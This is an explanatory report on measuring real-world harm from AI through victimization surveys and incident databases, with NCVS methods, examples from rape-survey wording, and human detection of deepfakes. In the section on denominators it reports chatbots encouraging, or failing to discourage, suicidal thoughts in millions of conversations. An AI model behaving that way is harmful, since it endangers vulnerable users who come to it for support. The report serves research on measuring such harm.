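# Survey methods for measuring real-world harm from deployed AI systems

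## How victimization surveys and AI incident databases count harm

A victimization survey asks a sample of people about harms they suffered in a stated period, whether or not they told the authorities. Governments use these surveys to measure crime, and researchers could use them to measure harm from deployed AI systems, such as fraud by cloned voice, sexual deepfakes, or benefits wrongly refused by an automated system. Most public knowledge of these harms now comes from AI incident databases, which catalogue events, mainly from news reports, in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. It is easy to confuse a survey's estimate of how many people were harmed with a database's count of recorded events.

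### Why governments began to ask the public

A crime enters police statistics only if someone notices it and tells the police, and an officer records it as an offence. Criminologists call the crimes missed along the way the dark figure of crime, and nobody can work out its size from police files. In the 1960s, to avoid relying on police records, a US presidential commission on law enforcement and the National Opinion Research Center asked members of the public what had happened to them. That work led to the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which began in 1972. One of its main findings was that victims did not report many crimes to the police.

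The survey still counts more violent crime than police records do. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the two, leaving out simple assault, the least serious category. For 2024, the survey estimated 8.9 victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, and victims said the police knew of 5.3 of those. Police agencies recorded 3.7 crimes per 1,000 residents. These figures are only loosely comparable because the police count includes homicides, crimes against businesses, and crimes against young children, homeless people and people in institutions, all of which the survey excludes.

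The figures do not always fall in that order. In 2020, the rate of crimes that victims said had been reported to the police was 2.8 per 1,000, while the police recorded 3.8. Between 2021 and 2022, the survey rate rose from 5.6 to 9.8, while the police rate barely changed, from 3.8 to 4.0. The two series alone cannot show whether crime rose that much or the survey overstated the increase.

### One interview, step by step

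The US Bureau of Justice Statistics sponsors the NCVS, and the Census Bureau carries it out. Tapp and Coen (2025) describe the procedure in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*. Census staff first select areas (large metropolitan areas, counties or groups of counties) and then addresses within them. In a normal year, the sample includes about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. Everyone aged 12 or over who lives at a selected address is eligible, and one responsible adult usually answers for crimes against the household, such as burglary. Each household stays in the sample for three and a half years, with seven interviews six months apart.

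An interviewer who calls in July asks about crimes from January to June, but not July. These six months are the reference period. The bureau files each crime under the year of the interview, so its estimates for 2024 cover crimes from July 2023 to November 2024.

The interview begins with screening questions, which are short, concrete prompts meant to help people recall events. One prompt includes guns, knives, frying pans, thrown bottles and face-to-face threats, and another lists places such as home, work and school. The interviewer asks people to mention an attack "even if you are not certain it was a crime", because they may not think of an assault by a relative or acquaintance as a crime.

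A yes at this stage leads to a second stage, the crime incident report, before anything is counted as a crime. In this report, the interviewer collects details of each event: when and where it took place, what the offender did, any weapon or injury, how the victim knew the offender, whether the police found out, and why or why not. These answers determine the type of crime, regardless of what the victim would call the event or which prompt jogged their memory. A sexual assault that someone recalls only on hearing the prompt about work is classified the same way as one recalled on hearing the prompt about sexual attacks. The rules can make fine distinctions. For example, a spoken threat of rape counts as threatened rape, but as attempted rape if the offender has a weapon.

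This design takes much, but not all, of the legal judgement away from the victim. For sexual violence, the answer options include the words "rape" and "sexual assault", so the victim's understanding of those words still affects the result. A fixed rule can also use only what the form asks about. The incident report has no question about psychological coercion and doesn't explicitly mention victims who were unable to consent, for instance because of drink or drugs. A survey of AI harm with the same design would ask people what happened and let analysts decide whether the event was an AI harm. That would make the decisions consistent, but analysts would still lack any facts the victim never had.

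The last step is weighting. Each respondent stands for some thousands of people, and statisticians adjust the weights so that the sample matches known population totals and makes up, as far as possible, for people who did not take part. For 2024 the weighted answers came to 6,671,640 violent victimizations in a population of 286,373,220 people aged 12 or over:

6,671,640 ÷ 286,373,220 × 1,000 = 23.3 per 1,000

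### What the 2024 survey found

These figures come from the survey's older questionnaire, which half of the 2024 sample (109,341 people in 69,396 households) answered. The other half received a redesigned questionnaire. Violent victimization here means rape or sexual assault, robbery, and aggravated or simple assault, and it includes threats and attempts. Of the 23.3 victimizations per 1,000 people, victims said that 11.2 (about 48%) had come to the attention of the police and 11.6 (about half) had not. The remaining 0.5 falls into neither group.

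The share varies widely by crime. Police learned of 75% of motor vehicle thefts but only 25% of other household thefts, and of 73% of robberies but 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Police files therefore understate the total and also distort the mix, because they miss about three quarters of some crimes and only about a quarter of others. The shares for single crimes should be read with caution, though. A year earlier, the share was 42% for robbery and 46% for rape and sexual assault. Both changes passed the bureau's significance test, but such large swings in one year, with half the usual sample, look at least partly like noise from small numbers.

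### Three databases and their definitions

There is no AI equivalent of police crime records. Laws in the European Union and California require some companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these duties are narrow and that neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports. The public record consists largely of collections that outsiders compile from news reports.

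The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who send in articles and on human editors who check them. Its editors define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain how editors apply this definition. They record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether it is true. They exclude an event if the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

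The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. An incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm must be injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

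AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open repository, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its editors select entries by hand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives AIAAIC's 2025 definition of an incident: a sudden event, known or unknown, that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm. An earlier wording, in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), did not mention harm.

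The same event can be classified differently under each definition. A woman is about to send money to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice, and a bank employee stops her. Atherton and McGregor treat this as near harm, so it enters the AI Incident Database as an incident if someone has documented it. Under the OECD's definitions it would presumably be a hazard, as no money was lost. For AIAAIC, the classification depends on whether the event becomes public, because publicity is part of its definition of an incident. A victimization survey, by contrast, exists to find events that never became public.

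### A count without a denominator

In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 entries from AIAAIC. The OECD monitor has about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because its software collects articles on an event for only four days and may enter later coverage as a new event. The AI Incident Database attaches all coverage of an incident to one record, and Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted between 1 and 58 reports per incident there.

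When Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025 it held 962 incidents. It has since grown by half. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI harm grew by half, and the reason has little to do with careless editing. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes together how much people use AI systems (the exposure), how often a given amount of use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to come to light. In effect it is a product:

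recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

If use of AI systems doubles, the systems become half as dangerous per use, and journalists become twice as likely to write about each case, the count in an incident database doubles even though the amount of harm has not changed. A reader could not tell this from a real doubling of harm using the database alone, because it has no record of the people who used the same systems and were not harmed. A survey interviews those people too.

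As an example, Mengesha and colleagues examined conversations in which people in the United States turned to a chatbot for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged those thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the total number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from roughly 60% to 33%. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Still, even a complete count of incidents could not have shown that the share fell, because calculating it also requires the total number of conversations.

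Databases can describe each incident in more depth than surveys can. An entry can name the developer, the organisation that deployed the system and the people it harmed, and anyone can check the sources. This detail let Richards and colleagues compare how companies responded to different kinds of failure, from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, although they warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. A survey of ordinary size finds few victims of any one harm and collects only as much about each as fits into an interview. The NCVS leaves out homicide because it can't interview the dead, and a survey of AI harm would likewise miss people who died in a crash or by suicide, whose cases are among the best documented in the databases. Surveys are useful for measuring harm that is too common or too private to make the news. Mengesha and colleagues give sexual deepfakes made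 without consent as an example of common harm and their chatbot case as an example of private harm, and they call for prevalence surveys and company data on both.

### The basic measures

Prevalence is the share of people who experienced a harm at least once in a period. Incidence is the number of harmful events in the period, usually per 1,000 people. In the NCVS for 2024, the prevalence of violent victimization was 1.45%, or 14.5 people per 1,000. There were 23.3 victimizations per 1,000 people, an average of about 1.6 per victim. The NCVS counts one victimization for each victim in an incident, so a robbery of two people together is one incident and two victimizations.

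An invented example brings in the remaining measures. A survey asks 10,000 adults whether anyone used a cloned voice to cheat them in the past year. In truth 200 of them were victims, 150 once and 50 three times. Prevalence is 200 in 10,000, or 2%. There were 150 + 150 = 300 events, so incidence is 30 per 1,000. The answers do not quite match the truth:

| | Answered yes | Answered no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
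| Victims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true victims whom the question counts as victims, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-victims whom it counts as non-victims, here 9,702 of 9,800, or 99%. The survey would report a prevalence of 2.58%:

measured prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence) = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0258

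The estimate was too high even though the question missed a fifth of the victims, because 1% of the many non-victims is more people than 20% of the few victims. More than a third of the people who said yes were not victims. With a specificity of 99.6%, there would have been about 39 false yes answers instead of 98, and the survey would have reported 1.99%, almost exactly the true rate. A fifth of the people counted as victims would still have been non-victims, so a correct total doesn't prove that the question works.

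### From the event to the published figure

Errors can enter at every point between an event and an estimate. For example, a man who sent money to a caller with a cloned copy of his daughter's voice may never find out that the voice was synthetic, so he cannot make the attribution, the judgement that an AI system played a part. If he does know, a survey that defines the harm as a "deepfake" may still miss his case, because he would not use that word for a phone call. He may also forget the call or misdate it. Misdating that moves an event into or out of the reference period is called telescoping, and survey designers counter it by bounding, which means using an earlier interview to exclude older events. He may also remember the call but not mention it because his wife is in the room. A harm that the victim does not mention to the survey is undisclosed. An unreported harm is one that he did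 not take to the police, a regulator, a company or a database, though he might well tell an interviewer about it.

A victim may also never be surveyed. The NCVS does not cover people in prisons, in hospitals or on military bases. In 2024, 60% of eligible households took part, and 81% of eligible people within them, so a little under half of eligible people responded. Weighting corrects for nonresponse only if the people who didn't respond had experiences like those of similar people who did. The estimate also varies by chance with who is sampled. Tapp and Coen give a 95% confidence interval of 20.3 to 26.3 around the rate of 23.3, but it covers only this sampling error, not errors from forgetting, silence, misunderstanding or false reports.

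Comparisons introduce further errors, even when each estimate is sound. If people call more things "AI" than they did the year before, the measured rate of harm can rise while actual harm stays the same, a problem called definitional drift. Two countries may also show different rates because their residents answer the same question differently after the same experience. In that case the survey lacks measurement invariance, and the gap between the countries could reflect differences in harm, in how people answer, or in both.

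## Defining an AI harm and wording the question

Every survey question about AI harm depends on a definition, even if its author never wrote one down. Suppose a boy uses an app to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude image, which circulates around their school for months. The app did what its maker built it to do, the girl in the picture has never used it, and several hundred pupils have seen the image. Two surveys could give very different answers about how many AI harms occurred and who suffered them, and both could be right by their own definitions.

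### Four choices

One choice is whether to count exposure as harm or only injury. The pupils were exposed to an AI-made image, while the girl suffered an injury, in the wide sense that includes distress and damage to a reputation. Exposure is much more common than injury and easier to ask about, so a survey that counts it as harm will report a great deal of harm, even though a person can see many deepfakes without being injured. Researchers still need to measure exposure, if only to work out how often it leads to injury.

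Survey designers also have to choose between asking about events and asking about lasting conditions. The boy posted the image on a particular day, and a survey can count events like that. The girl's dread of going to school lasted for months, and a question about it ("do you now avoid...?") would measure prevalence but not incidence. Databases mostly miss such conditions. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking, rarely appear there. A survey could ask about them, but the more slowly a condition develops, the harder it is to trace to an AI system.

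Designers must also decide whether to count misuse by another person as well as malfunction, and whether to count harm to people who never used the system. Both decisions matter a great deal for generative AI. Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents from the two databases and found that most arose from the way people used the system, often maliciously, and that most hurt someone other than the user. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering AI more broadly, found that the vast majority hurt the person interacting with the system. Both analyses rely on press reports, so neither gives the true proportions. A survey that asked whether an AI system had "gone wrong" would miss the girl, because the app worked. A survey that screened out people who don't use AI would also miss her.

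Including bystanders risks double counting. If the girl, her mother and her best friend all say yes, the survey counts one injury three times. A simple remedy is to ask people only about what happened to themselves and put any questions about their children in a separate block.

### CSET's four elements

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents a scheme that makes users settle most questions about what counts as an AI harm in advance. Hoffmann and Frase developed it after a year of annotating about 100 entries in the AI Incident Database. Under the scheme, a case counts as an AI harm only if it has an affected entity, a harm event or "harm issue", an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

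The entity can be a person, a company, a place or the natural environment. Population surveys can only collect answers from people, so measuring harm to rivers or elections requires other methods.

A harm event is harm that definitely occurred. A harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have, and a near miss is an issue in which it almost did. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue but not a near miss. An interviewer could learn about the near miss from the pedestrian, but there would be no witness to interview about the empty junction. A survey of AI harm could count near misses, as the NCVS counts threats and attempts, provided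 it published them separately.

A harm is directly linked to an AI system if it would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently, even if the system was not the only cause. The AI Incident Database's editors use a similar test. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. CSET does not count this as an AI harm, even though the train ran on AI. It does count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the model in the self-driving Uber that hit her struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. Harm from misuse can also qualify. CSET counts deepfake pornography, so it would count the schoolgirl's case.

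Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave "AI system" for each user of the scheme to define. A survey designer can often avoid the term by naming products or describing what they do. This also gives some protection if people's idea of "AI" changes between surveys.

The scheme also separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or distress. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. An annotator working from a news report has to guess whether this caused the referee or the fans emotional distress or was just a nuisance. An interviewer could ask them, so surveys may be better suited than databases to measuring intangible harm.

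The definition excludes a fair number of incidents. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which cover the entries that CSET's annotators have classified, 19 of 35 incidents in arts, entertainment and recreation met the definition of AI harm, as did 21 of 28 in transport and storage.

However, the scheme has no severity threshold. CSET's own coding counts any physical injury, even scraped skin, and Hoffmann and Frase left severity to later work. This matters little in a database built from the news, since journalists seldom write about such minor injuries. But survey respondents would report many of them, and the trivial cases would far outnumber the serious ones.

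### Asking about acts instead of crimes

A definition that works for analysts can still make a bad survey question. For example, few people could say whether they had experienced "a harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system". Designers of crime surveys faced the same difficulty when asking about rape, and the resulting dispute produced some of the best evidence on how much wording affects answers.

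PreventConnect's *Comparing National Data Sources* (2021) explains that the NCVS in effect asks whether people experienced a particular crime, while another US survey, the National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey, asks whether someone did a specific thing to them. A question that names a crime requires the respondent to remember what happened and classify it. A woman whose boyfriend forced her to have sex may remember it and still answer no to a question about rape, because she takes the word to mean an attack by a stranger. If the question describes the act instead, she only has to remember it, and the description may help her do so.

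In the 1980s Mary Koss and her colleagues wrote questions for their Sexual Experiences Survey by taking the elements of rape from statutes and describing them in graphic language. Researchers call such questions behaviourally specific. Critics, notably Neil Gilbert, objected that the questions also picked up conduct that was not criminal. As evidence, they cited the many women who answered yes to a description of rape but, when asked later in the same survey, did not say that they had been raped.

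### Two surveys of college women

Fisher (2004), in *Measuring Rape Against Women*, compared two telephone surveys of women at US colleges, both conducted in spring 1997. The surveys used the same sampling plan, the same survey firm and trained female interviewers. Each drew its students at random from 233 institutions and asked about the roughly seven months since the autumn term began. Like the NCVS, both used screening questions and then an incident report to classify each event.

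The two surveys differed mainly in their questions. One had 12 behaviourally specific screening questions on sexual victimization and stalking. Those about rape described a particular kind of penetration and the use or threat of force. The other took seven screening questions from the NCVS. One of these asked about being "forced or coerced to engage in unwanted sexual activity", without specifying what that might include.

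| | Behaviourally specific questions | NCVS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Women interviewed | 4,446 | 4,432 |
| Completed rape | 1.66% (74 women) | 0.16% (7 women) |
| Attempted rape | 1.10% (49 women) | 0.18% (8 women) |
| Verbal threat of rape | 0.31% (14 women) | 0.07% (3 women) |

The estimate of completed rape was ten times higher with the behaviourally specific questions. That ratio is imprecise because only seven women in the second survey fell into the category. If both groups are treated as simple random samples, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 5 to 23, though even a factor of 5 would be a very large effect. The comparison later appeared in a journal as *Effects of Survey Question Wording on Rape Estimates* (2009).

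The incident reports show why the second stage matters. In the first survey, women reported 325 incidents in response to the screening questions about rape. Analysts classified 90 of them as completed, attempted or threatened rape and 155 as some other sexual victimization. They could not classify another 59 because the woman had declined to answer a key question or did not know the answer, and 21 lacked enough detail. Screening questions about other things identified a further 109 incidents of rape. A survey that counted every yes to the rape screening questions as a rape would have reported 325 rapes instead of 199, and would have missed more than half of the 199.

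The surveys differed in more than wording. The letter sent to the first group mentioned "unwanted sexual experiences", while the letter to the second mentioned "criminal victimization". The first survey's interviews averaged 26 minutes, twice as long as the second's, and its incident report used different questions. Fisher accepts that the letters may have led one group to think more broadly than the other. But Gilbert's objection cannot explain most of the gap, because nearly half of the women classified as victims of completed rape in the first survey said they considered it rape. Counting only those women would still give a rate of roughly 0.8%, about five times the rate in the second survey.

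Ten years later, an expert panel's review of the NCVS, the National Research Council's *Estimating the Incidence of Rape and Sexual Assault* (2014), concluded that the survey was "highly likely" to be underestimating both crimes, though the panel could not measure by how much. The review identified four obstacles: a sample design inefficient for rare events, the crime-survey setting, a lack of privacy, and ambiguous words. Only the ambiguous words could readily be fixed without harming the estimates for other crimes. The panel therefore recommended a separate survey in a neutral setting, such as a health survey, with behaviourally specific wording in both the screening questions and the incident report. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, even the most conservative public health survey the panel considered had produced an estimate of completed rape five times that of the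 NCVS.

In 2014 and 2015 the Bureau of Justice Statistics and the research company Westat tested a new method by surveying about 5,800 women aged 18 to 49 in five metropolitan areas. The estimated rates of rape and sexual assault were so far above both the police figures and the NCVS that the bureau judged the method problematic. Neither gap proves that the new rates were too high, since police figures miss many rapes and the panel thought the NCVS did too. But these comparisons alone can't show how much of the increase was real. The bureau has since added more behaviourally specific language about rape and sexual assault to the redesigned NCVS, and has split long prompts into short examples, each with its own yes or no.

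The factor of ten may not apply to AI. Many people are reluctant to call what happened to them "rape". "AI harm" carries less stigma but is much vaguer, so a question that uses the term could undercount or overcount. Someone who lost money to a voice-cloning scam might not think of it as an AI harm, while someone else might count every silly answer from a chatbot. A survey could test this cheaply by asking a random half of its sample about "harm from AI" and the other half about specific acts.

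### What the UK's 67% measures

*How do people feel about AI?*, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported that 67% of the UK public had experienced AI-generated harm at least a few times. The institutes used a good sample, drawn from a panel whose members the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random. They invited 5,650 panel members in October and November 2024, and 3,513 (62%) took part. Most answered online, but 222 answered by telephone, including people who do not use the internet. The institutes included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills and extra Black and Asian people, then weighted the results to match the population.

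The harm question covered four kinds of online harm that "may have been AI-generated". False information was the most common, at 61%, followed by financial fraud or scams and deepfake images or videos, both at 58%, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate, at 39%. Overall, 67% of people had experienced at least one of these a few times and 39% had experienced at least one many times, with some people in both groups.

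The 67% is therefore an estimate of how many UK adults believe they have come across such material, some of which AI may have produced. The estimate is fairly precise, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. It does not measure how many people AI has injured, because someone who recognised a deepfake of a politician and scrolled past counts the same as someone whose own face was in a pornographic video. "Experienced" is equally vague for fraud, since it could cover both a person who deleted a scam email and one who lost their savings.

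The link to AI is also weak. Hateful posts and scams existed long before generative AI, and respondents could count material written without AI because the question said "may have been". For each of the four items, at least 20% of respondents were unsure whether what they had seen was AI-generated, but the report's summary calls all of it "AI-generated harms". The report gives no reference period, so the 67% is not an estimate of prevalence in any particular year.

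An incident report could have cleared up much of this, but the survey had no second stage with extra questions for respondents who said yes. The institutes put every question to every respondent because they wanted to keep the samples as large as possible. That was reasonable for a survey that was mainly about attitudes and covered eight uses of AI as well as regulation.

The differences between groups are also consistent with the survey measuring exposure. Among people aged 18 to 24, 85% had encountered deepfakes. Men reported more exposure than women, and the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that women may be protecting themselves by posting and interacting less online. If so, using exposure to measure harm would count a woman who stopped posting photographs for fear of deepfakes as less harmed, although having to post less could itself be a harm.

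### From 0.01% to 72%

Estimates of how often people use chatbots for their mental health differ even more. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with two published figures. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's use of media, reported that 72% of teenagers have used AI chatbots as "companions".

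The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI looked for rare emergencies and counted messages, and one person may send hundreds in a week, nearly all of them about something else. Common Sense Media counted people who had used a chatbot for company, a broad category that may include teenagers who never discussed a mental health problem with it. Neither figure is an estimate of harm, because a chatbot may help someone in an emergency, and a teenager may use one for company without being harmed.

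McBain and colleagues tested how much the definition alone affected the estimate by applying two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The narrow definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The broad definition required only that mental health came up, even peripherally, and 30,394 conversations (4.90%) met it, 23 times as many.

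Some of the 23-fold gap could come from mistakes by the language model that sorted the conversations. When human reviewers checked its work on 370 conversations, its specificity was 95%. At that rate, wrongly flagged conversations alone could make up about 5% of all conversations, as many as the broad definition found. The real error rate for the broad definition may be lower, because the reviewers checked only one general yes-or-no label on a small sample.

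McBain and colleagues recommend reporting separately on crisis conversations, clinically framed conversations and broader emotional conversations. A survey of AI harm could likewise report exposure, action and injury separately, so that readers do not mistake one for another.

### A question about medical advice

Suppose a survey counts injuries to people's health after they acted on wrong medical advice from a chatbot. This definition covers only injury events that happen to the user. It excludes exposure to wrong advice without injury, lasting conditions, harm to anyone else, and misuse by another person. Following the panel's advice on measuring rape, the interviewer would introduce it as a health survey and would not mention AI harm.

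An opening question would ask whether the respondent had asked a chatbot about their own health since 1 June, assuming a six-month reference period and an interview in early December. This gives the number of people exposed. Those who say yes would hear the screening question:

> Since 1 June, have you done any of these things because of something a chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, told you about your own health?
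>
> - Started or stopped taking a medicine, or changed the dose?
> - Put off seeing a doctor or nurse, or decided not to go?
> - Tried a treatment, a diet or a supplement?
> - Done anything else about your health?

The interviewer would wait for a yes or no after each example. The question asks people why they did something, which they can usually answer, and not what caused an illness, which they often can't. The follow-up questions, partly modelled on the Bureau of Justice Statistics' new screening procedure, would be:

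1. How many times did this happen, and in which month each time? Was it part of anything else you have already told me about?
2. What did you ask the chatbot, and what did it tell you?
3. What did you do? What would you have done if it had not given you that answer?
4. What happened to your health afterwards?
5. Has a doctor, nurse or pharmacist told you that the advice was wrong, or wrong for you?
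6. Because of what happened, did you need medical treatment that you would not otherwise have needed? Were you unable to do your usual activities for three days or more? Did you stay in hospital overnight? Do you still have a health problem because of it?

If a person stopped taking tablets and cancelled an appointment because of the same advice, the first follow-up ensures that this counts as one event. The second half of question 3 is CSET's counterfactual test in everyday language. Reviewers with medical training would then read the answers and decide whether the advice was wrong and whether it probably led to the injury. Question 5 would help them but would not be conclusive, because a doctor may never have heard about the advice.

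An event would pass the severity threshold if the reviewers confirmed the link and the respondent answered yes to any part of question 6. The designers would publish hospital stays and continuing health problems separately as serious cases. The three-day limit is arbitrary, and a one-day limit would produce a higher estimate. The designers should therefore set the limit before they see any results and publish the number of injuries below it.

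Four invented respondents show how the rules would work. A woman stops taking her blood pressure tablets because a chatbot says she no longer needs them, and two weeks later she spends a night in hospital. Her case passes the survey's threshold and is serious. A man puts off having a mole checked for a month on a chatbot's advice, and the mole turns out to be harmless. He acted on the advice but suffered no injury, so CSET would at most call this a harm issue. Another woman tries a supplement a chatbot suggested and has a stomach ache for an afternoon. If the advice was wrong, CSET's coding would probably count her injury, since even scraped skin qualifies, but it falls below the survey's threshold. Another man reads some absurd advice and ignores it. He would count only as exposed, although the UK survey could have counted him as having experienced harm from false information.

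A father who gave his daughter the wrong dose of a medicine would answer no, because the question is about his own health. Parents would need a second version about their children. The survey would also miss some injuries to the respondents themselves. If a woman's illness gets worse and she never learns that the advice was wrong, she may blame bad luck and answer no to every part of question 6. The reviewers could still see from question 2 that the advice was wrong, but under these rules her case would not meet the threshold.

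## Whether people can tell that AI was involved

People can't tell an interviewer that AI was involved in a harm if they never learned that it was, however carefully the question is worded. A man whose bank refuses him a loan knows about the refusal but may not know whether a clerk or a computer program made the decision. The less of the AI system victims can see, the more serious this problem is.

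### Visible, suspected and hidden AI

A person who follows a chatbot's medical advice can tell that AI was involved, so surveys should miss few of these cases because people didn't recognize the AI. They will miss some, though. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that people in its UK survey may have used AI without knowing it, because some search engines have it built in. Surveys are more likely to overestimate the harm, because someone who knows that a chatbot played a part may blame it for an illness that would have got worse anyway.

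Victims of phone scams can suspect that a voice was cloned with AI, but they can't be certain. Some mistake a cloned voice for a human one, and others mistake a human impostor for a clone. A survey's estimate of voice-cloning scams will be too low if the first mistake is more common and too high if the second is.

When software helps to decide a welfare claim, a loan or a job application, the applicant usually can't see that AI was involved, so a survey will almost certainly count too few cases. In the UK survey, only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of its use to judge whether someone will repay a loan, while 93% had heard of driverless cars. Even these low figures overstate people's ability to attribute harm to AI, since a claimant who has heard of such tools still doesn't know whether one handled her own claim. The institute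 did not ask people whether they had experienced these uses, reasoning that they would probably find it difficult to say.

People also sometimes blame a hidden AI system that wasn't involved. A rejected job applicant who has read about hiring algorithms may blame one when a manager rejected his CV. But while so few people know about these systems, they probably miss an AI system's involvement far more often than they wrongly blame one. A survey that ranked AI systems by the number of victims who named them would therefore put chatbots well above welfare software, even if welfare software did more harm.

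### How well people recognise AI-made material

For each online harm in the UK survey, at least 20% of people were unsure about AI's role, and recent experiments suggest that many of the others should have been unsure too.

The most useful experiment on voices is in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial service and played short clips, half real and half cloned, to 300 listeners. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners tended to judge clones to be human.

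Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested a situation closer to that of a fraud victim. They wrote the openings of four scam calls, had synthetic voices and human speakers deliver them, and asked 22 people to tell which was which. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The exact figure means little with so few listeners and only two human speakers, who may have sounded artificial because they were reading scripted hesitations. Still, the errors ran in both directions. Most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI.

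Results for images vary much more. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people were right 54% of the time. In Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 people were right 85.2% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of pictures. Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases, while many of Kim and Kim's participants said they had relied on a painting-like look, which suggests that some of the portraits had a recognisable style. Offenders choose the pictures their victims see, and they have an incentive to choose convincing ones.

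*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) showed about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, muted five-second videos of people speaking. The volunteers caught 52.6% of clips from recent video generators and wrongly called 24% of real clips fake. They did much better on fakes from two existing collections, catching 74.5% and 69.8%. The detection rate also varied by generator, from 77% down to 25%. Volunteers called clips from the generator with the lowest rate fake about as often as real clips, so they could not tell the two apart.

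Text seems to be harder to recognise as AI-generated than images or voices. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and extracted 34 estimates of accuracy. Only eight were clearly better than chance: all three for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. The count for text is too low, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges and ignored how many items each one judged. A study with only two or three judges could not count as better than chance even if they made no mistakes. For example, two admissions raters spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and their results were not counted. Still, several of the larger text studies also found that accuracy was close to chance.

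### Which way people guess

Surveys would overcount AI involvement if people who could not tell always guessed "AI". The averages in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) do not show a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, although the paper reports one. Its 87 participants recognised about 57% of the AI clips and mistook 36% of the real ones for AI, so they called about 46% of all clips AI when half were. The bias appeared only in some material, notably real footage of nature, which participants mistook for AI slightly more than half the time.

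*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between how people say they guess and how they actually guess. In one group 70% of people, and in another 89%, said they assume an image is AI-generated when they can't decide. Yet the first group had mistaken only 20% of real images for AI and had missed 42% of the AI-generated ones.

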